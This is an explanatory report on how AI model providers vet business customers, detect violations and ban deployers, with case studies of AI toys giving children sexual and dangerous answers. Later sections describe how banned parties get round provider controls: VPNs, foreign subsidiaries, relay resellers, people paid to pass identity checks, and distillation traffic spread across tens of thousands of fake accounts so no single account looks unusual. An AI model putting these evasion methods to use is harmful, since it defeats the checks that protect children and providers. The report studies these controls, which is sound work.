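Model providers do have narrower reporting duties. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Neither duty covers a customer that merely seems suspicious. If a provider discovers that a toy company has lied about its product, it can close the account and tell nobody. The toy company's next provider and the consumer authority in the child's country then start with no information.

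US law also allows banks to share information about suspected money laundering with each other, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Model providers that wanted to warn competitors about a customer would have to work out for themselves how to do so legally under privacy and competition law.

### Vetted access to dangerous abilities

Providers apply their strictest checks to models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The same question about a flaw in a bank's software may come from the bank's security contractor or from a thief. The provider often can't tell which from the text of the request, so it needs to know something about the person asking. BlueDot contrasts a genuine cybersecurity firm, which may need the ability to find such flaws, with an unknown entity based in North Korea.

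In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for sensitive defensive work. Companies can request access for whole teams. When OpenAI described GPT-5's safety measures in August 2025, it also said it planned to offer a less restricted version to vetted life-science institutions, depending on their purpose and security. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. Some vetting continues after admission. *Beyond Training* reports that Google's cloud has a separate 60-day monitoring tier for Mythos and certain other Claude models where the use could be either defensive or harmful.

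These programmes resemble enhanced due diligence, the heavier checks that banks reserve for riskier customers. They show that model providers can examine a customer's purpose and institution when they think the danger justifies it. But a company making a talking bear doesn't need a model that can hack into banks, so it will probably never face these checks.

### A fictitious toy company signs up

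The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested the checks a toy company faces by applying for developer access from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results in March 2026 in *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. According to da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the group applied as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", so any human reviewer should have been able to tell what the company intended to make.

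Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked testers "no substantive vetting questions". They wanted basic information such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

The group then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes on each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten version of an NBC News report, identifies the three as Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The testers therefore got access to Anthropic's platform despite the questions it asked them.

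Google prohibits the use of its models in products directed at people under 18, yet it admitted a customer whose name suggested a banned use. OpenAI and Anthropic allow children's products if the developer supplies safeguards, so admitting a toy company didn't break their rules, but they failed to find out whether the safeguards existed. Anthropic was better placed than OpenAI to follow up because it had asked about children.

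Even Anthropic's question depended on how customers described themselves. NBC's reporters found that Anthropic never showed its extra guidelines for products used by minors to developers who signed up as "individuals" rather than "organisations". A one-person toy business, or a larger one that chose the wrong option, could miss them.

The test measured only what happens at sign-up. The bear was a simulation that no child used, and a provider might have intervened later if it had gone on sale. OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against violations, and that it runs automated classifiers to help prevent its services from being used to harm minors. This is a reasonable defence of admitting customers quickly if later detection works, but it means the provider waits for evidence of a problem in conversations that children may already be having.

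PIRG also found more than 20 toys sold online whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and five whose makers claimed to use Google's. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, so the real numbers may be lower. Cross was surprised by how little the providers asked, and said in their place she would at least want a list of everyone who had declared that their product was for children.

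### What changed after the test

OpenAI's verification scheme was almost a year old when PIRG published its results, so having a scheme was not enough. OpenAI has since revised its policies, including its protections for children and teenagers. Its new approval rule for model routers does not affect toy companies, because an app that uses a model for its own features does not need approval (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, 2026).

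OpenAI announced practical resources for developers and a new tool for detecting abuse material in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026. These may help a conscientious toy company, but they don't show OpenAI which of its customers make toys. That month, Cross was still complaining that AI companies left toy safety to "unvetted third parties", according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

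The companies that make and sell the toys have faced at least as much public pressure. On 12 March 2026, US senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI toy companies for deceptive marketing and breaches of children's privacy, in a letter published by Gillibrand's office (2026). They also questioned why OpenAI, which says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, would work with the toymaker Mattel. On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe.

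Amazon first replied that it required sellers to obey the law. By 3 December it was removing many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). A retailer has an advantage over a model provider in checking toys, because it can get the finished toy and have someone talk to it.

### Proposals for wider checks

Proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on access to AI differ mainly in what would trigger a check. Some writers want checks on access to computing power, so that cloud companies would vet customers who train large models. Checks on access to models would cover people who use existing models.

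BlueDot's outline would apply the check to users of models with harmful capabilities. A safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), apparently from NVIDIA, bases the check on volume and lists KYC screening "for users with high output needs". *Beyond Training* describes a lighter measure for every API customer, which would let regulators or auditors trace a particular deployment through the provider's logs.

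*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a related proposal for *AI agents*, systems that act on someone's behalf. Agents that take economically significant actions would need a registered legal identity, which businesses would have to check before dealing with them. A milder version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. The article compares this to the way banks already face heavier know-your-customer (KYC) duties than coffee shops.

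| Scheme | Whom it covers | What triggers the check | Who would require it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot Impact's outline | Users of models with harmful capabilities | The model's abilities | Government, through a duty on AI companies |
| Framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Heavy users | Volume of output | The developer itself |
| *Beyond Training* | Every API customer | Opening an account | Provider, with access for regulators or auditors |
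| *How to Count AIs* | AI agents | Significant transactions, or only those in high-risk fields | Legislation |
| OpenAI's approval rule | Routers and gateways | Passing on direct access | OpenAI |

Most of these checks would not apply to the toy company. Its model need not have dangerous abilities, a start-up with a few thousand toys may use little computing, and the company keeps the model inside its own product. Only the check on every API customer would cover it, and that check would record who the company is but not whether its bear is safe. The product is risky because its users are small children, so a scheme meant to protect them would have to include questions about the product's users.

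OpenAI's approval rule goes furthest on sharing information, because it requires approved services to coordinate their enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary, takes this to mean that a user banned by one service must also lose access through the others. One affected service, b.ai, has more than two million users and lets them log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. Huxiu thinks b.ai will have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. The sharing covers only OpenAI's own network, so a banned user could still apply to Anthropic or Google without either company knowing about the ban.

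### Privacy and stolen documents

Developers objected to identity checks as soon as OpenAI introduced them. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that a "partner" holding people's biometric data could go bankrupt or be hacked, leaving them with little recourse. The worry is realistic, because in October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users.

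To limit what it holds, Anthropic has Persona Identities, a verification company, collect and store the IDs and selfies. Persona may use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic can look at the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not copy the images. Anthropic limits how long Persona keeps them and says it doesn't use them to train models. This arrangement leaves fewer places to steal the documents from, but it also makes Persona a more valuable target.

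Deleting everything would be safer for honest customers, but would conflict with one purpose of KYC. A provider has to keep some record of a person to recognise them after a ban or to stop them from verifying two organisations. It could delete the photographs and keep a cryptographic hash of the document number, which would be far less useful to a thief.

How much privacy is lost also depends on whom the provider checks. BlueDot points out that many people use chatbots almost as therapists or friends, and that connecting such conversations to a verified name could do serious harm. When a provider checks a deployer, it identifies a company and perhaps one of its directors. Much of that information is already in public registers, and the check needn't identify the children who talk to the toy. KYC is therefore easier to justify for businesses that build products than for ordinary users, although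 Anthropic's published scheme mainly concerns ordinary users.

### Small and foreign developers

A multinational company can assign a lawyer to produce registration documents. Producing them may be much harder for a student in Nairobi or a two-person firm in Izmir, especially if the documents are in another language or the national ID exists only on a phone. OpenAI does not accept digital IDs, scans or photocopies, and Anthropic has similar exclusions.

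Some developers have passed the identity check but still not received access. In another forum post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer complained that the verification company had accepted their ID but OpenAI had refused access without an explanation or a second chance. Under OpenAI's current rules, some customers may be able to retry or appeal, but staff cannot manually override a result or give further details about a decision. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for requesting help.

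A refusal without reasons is particularly bad for a foreign company, which may not know whether the problem was a blurry photograph, a translation error or the country on the passport. It also makes the check less useful, because a company that isn't told what to correct has more reason to try a reseller that doesn't check its customers.

### A known company with an unsafe product

The most serious objection in the toy example is that verifying a company's identity does little to show whether its product is safe. FoloToy sold its Kumma bear under its own name, and PIRG easily identified the company when the bear talked to testers about sex. Alilo, which makes a talking bunny for children as young as three, is just as easy to find. A passport check on its director would not have stopped the bunny from giving sexually explicit answers in PIRG's tests in 2025, and again in 2026 after the company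 had said it was conducting a rigorous review.

An identity check by OpenAI might not have reached the toy company Alilo. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from its domain (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). If a toy company gets its model through an intermediary, the provider's check may establish only who the intermediary is. Unofficial resale of the kind that *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents makes this worse because the sellers are already breaking the provider's terms and have little reason to name their customers.

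Knowing who the customer is still helps after a violation. A ban is harder to evade if the provider knows the company's registration number and directors as well as its email address. A verified name could also give a foreign authority someone to pursue, if the provider had to disclose it. Neither effect makes a bad product safe, but each makes selling one harder or riskier. These effects matter most for anonymous sellers that authorities struggle to find under ordinary law, and least for companies like Alilo.

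### Checks scaled to risk

Banks meet similar objections by checking high-risk customers more thoroughly than others, and a model provider could do the same. Suppose it has 100,000 new business customers a year, a full review costs $200, and a short questionnaire costs $1 to process. Reviewing everyone would cost $20 million. If the provider sent everyone the questionnaire and fully reviewed only the 2,000 customers whose answers suggested a high risk, it would spend $100,000 on questionnaires and $400,000 on reviews, or $500,000 in total. The other 98,000 customers would not have to show a passport, so the provider would also hold far fewer documents that could be stolen.

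The saving depends on asking about the right risks. For a toy company, the questionnaire should ask whether children will use the product, which countries it will be sold in, and who is responsible for testing it. If children will use it, the provider should review the product itself, including its system prompt, its filters and its behaviour in long conversations. Daily Voice reports that the safety filters of two toys in PIRG's 2026 tests became less reliable as conversations continued, so a reviewer who asked a toy only a few questions could miss the problem.

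A dishonest company can answer "no", but it then has to keep its requests consistent with the lie. An instruction to play a friendly bear for a six-year-old would be hard to reconcile with a claim to make accounting software. The provider could also close the account because of the false answer, without having to prove that any conversation harmed a child.

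## Detecting violations and cutting off access

Because providers admit most deployers without examining their products, they have to find most violations after the products are on sale. Software screens traffic and accounts, and staff investigate some of the cases that the software flags or outsiders report. If staff confirm a violation, the provider can warn the deployer, require extra safeguards, or suspend or terminate its access.

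### Finding a violation

Automated screening relies on *classifiers*, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text or an image is to belong to a category such as sexual content or weapons advice. A classifier can check a request before the model answers it, and the answer before the deployer receives it. If the estimate is high enough, the system may block the answer, save the exchange for review, or both. Blocking one answer can prevent a particular harm, but establishing that the deployer is breaking the rules usually takes a pattern of requests.

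A classifier that reads only a chatbot's answers can miss violations that depend on the user's age. A provider may well allow a chatbot for adults to explain what bondage is, but the same explanation breaks the rules if it comes from a talking toy bear and the listener is six. The classifier will give both answers the same score. To distinguish them, its input must also include the fact that the customer makes toys, or a system prompt that happens to mention a child.

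Other signals come from the account. The provider may notice that forty new accounts share a payment card, that requests are arriving from an unsupported country, or that a customer is sending thousands of slight variations on one question, which can be a sign of distillation. These signals help expose fake identities but are much less useful against a properly registered company with a bad product.

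Outside complaints can cover things that never appear in a provider's logs, because the person complaining has used the product. They may come from parents, journalists, researchers, competitors or the police. But they tend to arrive late, and a small product with no press coverage may attract none.

Staff then read whatever exchanges the provider has kept, look for other accounts with the same owner, and try to work out whether the deployer or one of its users is at fault. OpenAI lets deployers attach a *safety identifier*, a scrambled code for each end user, to their requests. If one of a chatbot's 50,000 users keeps asking how to make a weapon, OpenAI can block only that person. Without the code, all the requests appear to come from the deployer.

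### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 break the rules. An automated screen catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 900 violators and 9,990 innocent customers, or 10,890 accounts in all. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts broke the rules, because innocent accounts outnumber violators by 999 to 1.

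If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off 9,990 lawful customers, and 100 violators would still have access. A person therefore has to review the flagged accounts, which would take about 2,700 hours at 15 minutes each. If the reviewers judged 95 per cent of cases correctly, they would ban 855 violators and about 500 lawful customers, so 37 per cent of the bans would be wrong.

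Screening a riskier group gives much better results. Suppose 2,000 of the customers said at signup that they make products for children, and 100 of these customers break the rules. The table applies the same screen to both groups.

| | All accounts | Makers of children's products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Violators | 1,000 | 100 |
| Violators flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 9,990 | 19 |
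| Share of flagged accounts that are guilty | 8% | 83% |

The screen might do worse than this on real toys, because it has to judge what is suitable for a child as well as what is dangerous for anyone. But even a large drop in accuracy would leave a list short enough for staff to check properly. That strengthens the case for asking about children at sign-up.

A provider can also make a screen more or less sensitive. For advice on biological weapons, it might accept a hundred false alarms to catch one real attempt. The same ratio would be hard to justify for a customer-service bot that swears.

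### What a provider cannot see

A model provider sees the text going in and out of its model, but not everything a toy does. Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* reports PIRG's finding that Miko 3, a small robot for children aged five to ten, shivered as if in dismay when a tester tried to leave. The robot's own software controls its motors, so the shiver may not appear in any request to a model provider. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, another toy took photographs even though the testers had turned on a setting meant to prevent this. A model provider would have no obvious way to discover that either.

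Some faults look harmless in the data the provider receives. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy that listened all the time and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. The model's provider would have received the overheard words as ordinary text, with no sign that the speakers weren't talking to the toy.

The provider also can't see what happens to an answer after it reaches the developer. OpenAI offers developers tools for detecting harmful content, but Landymore reports that FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead. OpenAI's logs might therefore contain an unsuitable answer that FoloToy's filter removed before the bear could say it.

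Providers also have trouble telling whether a user is a child. Simple vocabulary can suggest a young user, but a parent choosing a bedtime story may write in much the same way. Even if OpenAI's staff had known a user's age, they would have had trouble applying the company's rules in late 2025. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 was permitted to use any of its models. A month later, it told Harding that companies using its technology in products for children had to follow privacy and child-protection laws and obtain parental consent. A toy for six-year-olds would break the first rule but could comply with the second.

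When traffic passes through another company, it may be unclear whose model a product uses. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, lists OpenAI and Perplexity in its privacy policy among the companies that may receive a child's information. But OpenAI told NBC News that Curio was not a customer, according to an extract in *AI toys for kids* (2025). Both could be true if an intermediary held the account. A provider in that position would have to ask the intermediary for records, and might not know it needed to.

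Finally, providers agree not to keep some data. If OpenAI has excluded a customer's content from its logs, a classifier can still check requests as they pass through, but investigators may have nothing to read if a complaint arrives the next day. Even the standard 30-day retention period is short for a consumer product. If a parent complains six weeks after a conversation, the provider will have deleted it unless a classifier flagged it and the provider saved it.

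### From a warning to a ban

OpenAI's instructions for developers using GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, describe penalties less severe than closing an account. Classifiers sort requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, the API returns an error and OpenAI emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5 but can keep using other models.

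A provider may also demand changes to the product, as Anthropic's guidelines on products for minors allow. Warnings and required changes suit deployers that made a mistake or have a few abusive users. They are less suitable for a deployer that broke the rules on purpose, because they give it time to prepare to move elsewhere.

A provider cannot easily match a suspension or termination to the seriousness of the offence, as a court can with a fine. If it suspends a company that makes talking toys, every toy that relies on its model stops talking, including those that never said anything unsuitable. The provider can limit the damage only by choosing which models to withdraw and for how long. The same penalty may be a minor inconvenience to a large business with several model suppliers.

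A deployer that thinks a ban is a mistake can usually appeal, but the appeal goes to the provider that imposed it, and going to court or arbitration takes far longer. The deployer also needs to know what the provider thinks it did wrong. Providers have some reason to be vague, since a violator that learns which signal exposed it can avoid that signal next time. But a vague explanation affects an honest company much like an unexplained refusal at sign-up.

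### What the ban figures show

Anthropic reported banning about 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. Roughly 3.6 per cent of bans led to an appeal and 3.3 per cent of appeals succeeded, so Anthropic reversed about one ban in 850.

Anthropic reversed only one ban in 850, but its totals are compatible with very few wrongful bans or with a great many. In the invented example above, 500 of the provider's 1,355 bans, or 37 per cent, were mistakes. If 60 of those 500 customers appealed and all of them won, the provider would report reversing only 4 per cent of its bans. Anthropic may instead have made few mistakes, since many of the 1.45 million accounts may have been throwaways that spammers created in bulk, whose owners had little reason to appeal.

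Anthropic's ban totals combine deployers with individuals, so readers cannot tell from them what share of the bans concerned deployers. A ban that cuts off a company's 10,000 toys counts the same as a ban on one of a spammer's hundred free accounts. The totals also do not separate violations that Anthropic found itself from those that outsiders reported, a distinction readers would need to judge its monitoring.

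OpenAI's threat reports give more detail about fewer cases. By October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams, spread covert propaganda or tried to write malware. Most of these cases involve people misusing a model directly, and OpenAI chooses which ones to publish. A French consumer authority could not learn from either company's figures how many toy makers had lost access, or why.

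### FoloToy's bear

The best-documented ban on an offshore deployer began with PIRG's annual safety report. PIRG bought four AI toys for the report and tested three, because the fourth could not keep an internet connection. Of those three, Kumma, a $99 teddy bear, had the least consistent safeguards. AFP and NPR describe its maker, FoloToy, as based in Singapore, though the bear ships from China.

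Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model on a website. With GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it sometimes also advised them to ask an adult. It also explained sexual fetishes and asked which would be "the most fun to explore". Landymore reports that the testers got the bear onto sexual topics in about ten minutes.

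Murray and colleagues were running the bear on a model from Mistral, a French company, when they asked it how to light a match, although press coverage tended to attribute all of the bear's answers to OpenAI's model. OpenAI's classifiers could not have caught that conversation, because it never passed through OpenAI's systems. FoloToy was at fault with both models, because it had built a children's toy whose safety varied with a menu setting.

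PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. FoloToy at first suspended sales of only the affected bear, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, and then withdrew its whole range for a safety audit. Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* reports that OpenAI confirmed on Friday 14 November that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. Veltman's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) places the suspension in the following week, but the earlier date is more reliable because CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) quotes a PIRG statement dated 14 November that already mentions it. OpenAI therefore acted within about a day of the report's publication.

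OpenAI acted quickly once the story was public, but its monitoring seems to have achieved little before then. While preparing the report, PIRG asked OpenAI about other companies using its models in children's products, and OpenAI replied that it monitored its services for violations. The testers needed only one Kumma bear and a few conversations to find the problem, but OpenAI's monitoring had either missed it or flagged it without anyone acting.

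FoloToy put its toys back on sale on Monday 24 November, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Accounts differ on which AI model the bear used after that.

- **Around 24 November:** Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 on the menu where owners choose Kumma's model. Neither company replied when asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.
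- **27 November:** FoloToy's website said that the bear used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*.
- **December:** FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that the toys ran partly on GPT-5. OpenAI told NBC that FoloToy was still banned.
- **March 2026:** FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, and OpenAI still said that it had revoked the company's access, as Landymore reports.

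The Coze and GPT reports are compatible, because a bear with a menu of models can use both. FoloToy's menu is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statements. In a November headline, Landymore inferred from the menu that OpenAI had restored access, but OpenAI's two later denials make an official reinstatement unlikely. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had, or reaching OpenAI's models through another company or another account.

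OpenAI could have tested this by buying a bear, selecting GPT-5.1, saying an unusual sentence at a known time, and searching its logs for that sentence. A match would identify the account FoloToy was using. The search would fail if the account was exempt from logging or if the request went through a cloud company that keeps its own records, but even that would narrow down the possibilities. Whether OpenAI tried anything like this is not public.

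The suspension had a modest effect on FoloToy. The company lost about ten days of sales shortly before Christmas, then sold the same bear at the same price. It said it had strengthened its filters, and it stopped using GPT-4o, so children may have got a safer toy. Because FoloToy faced bad publicity at the same time as it lost GPT-4o, it is hard to know how much of this OpenAI caused.

OpenAI also acted against only the one company in the news. A week later, Amazon was still selling several other teddy bears that reportedly ran on OpenAI's models (Landymore, *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*). With the list of children's products that PIRG's R.J. Cross later called for, OpenAI could have checked all of them for the same fault that week.

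### Alilo's bunny

PIRG's second round of tests, published on 11 December 2025, included Alilo's talking bunny, which Alilo said used GPT-4o mini. One conversation began with Peppa Pig and *The Lion King* and ended with a list of fetishes. The bunny took about twenty minutes to reach sexual topics, twice as long as Kumma.

The packaging and manual for Alilo's toy both said it used ChatGPT, but OpenAI knew of no account or traffic belonging to Alilo, so this time it had no account to suspend. OpenAI began investigating whether Alilo was sending traffic through its API in some other way.

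A search by domain is weak evidence. It can find an account opened with an Alilo email address, or requests from servers under Alilo's name, but it would miss an account belonging to the factory that makes the electronics or to a software firm that supplies voices for many toys. The claim on the box may also have been false, in which case OpenAI could complain about the use of its product's name but would have no access to withdraw.

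Alilo's toys eventually lost a large part of the American market when Amazon removed them in December 2026, along with toys from Miko, Curio and several other brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay. Amazon could remove the bunny without knowing which model was inside it or who held the account. Fairplay told Giella that Amazon had missed a few toys and had not explained how it would approve new ones.

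Two US states will stop sales of some AI toys themselves, without relying on model providers to detect violations. California's four-year moratorium on certain AI companion toys for children under 16 begins on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year moratorium, which covers toys for children aged 12 and younger, begins on 22 February.

### What prompted other cut-offs

FoloToy lost access because of an outside test. Two years earlier, ByteDance, the much larger company that owns TikTok, had lost access after a news report. In December 2023 the technology site The Verge reported that ByteDance was secretly using OpenAI's API to help train its own language model, which OpenAI's terms prohibited. According to TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023), OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, although it said ByteDance's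 use appeared minimal. ByteDance admitted having used GPT's output to annotate training data, but said it had removed this data around the middle of the year.

Most of ByteDance's use went through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which may explain why OpenAI's own records showed so little of it. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in stopping a competitor from learning from its models. It suspended ByteDance before completing its investigation, imposing one of the more severe penalties without first trying milder ones.

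Other customers have lost access without being suspected of any misconduct. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked API access from China, where developers had been able to use the service even though OpenAI had never officially supported it there. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, the company gave no specific reason beyond an earlier announcement that it would act against API traffic from unsupported countries. A server's location is far easier to check than what a product says to children, so this kind of enforcement takes little effort. But it cuts off harmless products, such as a homework app in Shanghai, along with fraudulent ones.

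Providers find some serious violations themselves. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned the accounts as it identified them, and warned the organisations affected. The spies were using Anthropic's coding tool directly, so the evidence was in Anthropic's own systems, whereas much of the evidence about a toy built on a model is in the home of the child who uses it.

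Public cases probably exaggerate the role of journalists and campaigners. When a classifier leads a provider to ban a small deployer, neither company has much reason to announce it, whereas a ban that follows a news story usually gets reported too. The known cases show that outside pressure can lead to a ban within a day, but they can't be used to estimate how often monitoring alone leads to one.

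A change of owner can also end a contract. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which had acquired the maker of the coding tool Cursor, that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms, because other Elon Musk companies had broken their contracts. It cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* does not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule. xAI competes with OpenAI, so safety and commercial motives are again hard to separate.

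Cursor, which had negotiated a custom agreement and worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, got 76 days' notice, the maximum under its contract. It kept its existing models during that time, but OpenAI would not supply new ones. FoloToy, whose toys were talking to small children about sex, lost access within about a day. The greater urgency of FoloToy's case justifies much of the difference, but a small deployer on standard terms would have little chance of getting 76 days, even if it were cut off only because it had a new owner.

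## What a refused deployer can do next

FoloToy was selling its toys again about ten days after OpenAI suspended it, with ByteDance among its suppliers. A company that loses access to a model keeps its product, its customers and most of its software. It can try to get the same model through somebody else, sign up with another provider, or run an open-weight model. If any of these is cheap and easy, a refusal may move harmful conduct elsewhere without reducing it.

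### The same model through somebody else

Anthropic's ban on companies controlled from China is a good test of how effective a refusal can be, because Anthropic has both commercial and political reasons to enforce it. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, repeats the FT's account of how they got access. Ant Financial, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks that hide a user's location. Other companies used their foreign subsidiaries' accounts on cloud platforms, including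 Microsoft's Azure.

These practices reportedly broke neither US nor Chinese law, so public authorities had no offence to prosecute. They did break Anthropic's terms, whose ownership rule covers Chinese-controlled subsidiaries wherever they operate, but Anthropic had to rely on finding and closing the accounts.

Anthropic replied that it was the only leading AI company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad. It said it kept improving its detection and worked with partners to ban violators. It was also looking for signs of users' real location and targeting services that relay requests from China.

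Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that hidden code in it could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that an Anthropic employee described the code as a March experiment against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. The discovery may have kept more Alibaba engineers off Claude than Anthropic's own ban had. Hidden checks in a work tool could also worry customers who have broken no rules.

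Companies without a foreign subsidiary can buy from unauthorised resellers. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a large and fairly open market in relay services, which pass Chinese customers' requests to Anthropic through accounts that appear to be outside China. Customers include students, professors, hobbyists, software developers and companies. An occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building told The Information that six of the building's about 30 tenants were selling access to US models (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

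Different businesses supply the accounts, run the relays and find the customers. If Anthropic closes one relay's accounts, the others carry on, and Qian says a new relay can be running within hours. Chinese rules require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. The relay business seems to break these rules, unlike Ant's use of its Singapore accounts, but small operators mostly escape punishment.

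Relays typically charge 70 to 90 per cent less than Anthropic does, so a customer that Anthropic refuses may pay less than one it accepts. But the customer can't tell which model is answering, and some relays substitute a cheaper one. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services by a German research centre, in which a model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, while the official service scored 84 per cent. The relay's operator can also keep every request and answer. Some Chinese developers say that operators make their real profit by selling these records as training data, but Qian could not verify how common this is.

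A hobbyist might accept these risks for a 90 per cent discount. A toy company would be trusting an anonymous business to handle children's conversations and choose the model, and it could lose access without notice. Those risks may deter a company with a brand to protect, but probably not an anonymous seller of an image app.

Resale also hides the deployer from Anthropic, which sees only the relay's account. Stricter identity checks have created a trade in other people's identities. According to Qian, agents recruit people in lower-income countries to pass checks for buyers, and those people may suffer the consequences if somebody later uses their identity for fraud.

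### Copying a model through false accounts

Some companies that Anthropic excludes want to train their own models on its models' answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

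Anthropic said then that it had built new detection tools and tightened checks on the types of account that copiers most often exploited. In a letter to the US Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June, it blamed operators linked to Alibaba for a later, larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Alibaba's Qwen laboratory in the letter and counted 25,000 fake accounts. The higher total may partly reflect better detection, but the bans and new checks had not ended the copying.

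Spread evenly over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning. No single account need look unusual, so Anthropic has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending similar questions. It reports that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed such questions with unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic treats the unrelated requests as camouflage. Qian thinks that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, have misread the relay market, and that most of its users are ordinary customers who want cheap access, with any copying laboratories a small part. Both descriptions could fit the same network. If relays do sell their records, a laboratory that sent no requests itself could train on the answers that ordinary customers paid for.

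Anthropic has a stake in its account, since it competes with the laboratories it accuses and favours export controls that would hold them back. It bases its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own platforms. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China gave Anthropic's account some support. They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy American models. The committees also think that much of China's apparent progress depends on such copying. If they are right, refused deployers can get some of the copied abilities by downloading Chinese open-weight models.

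### Moving to another provider

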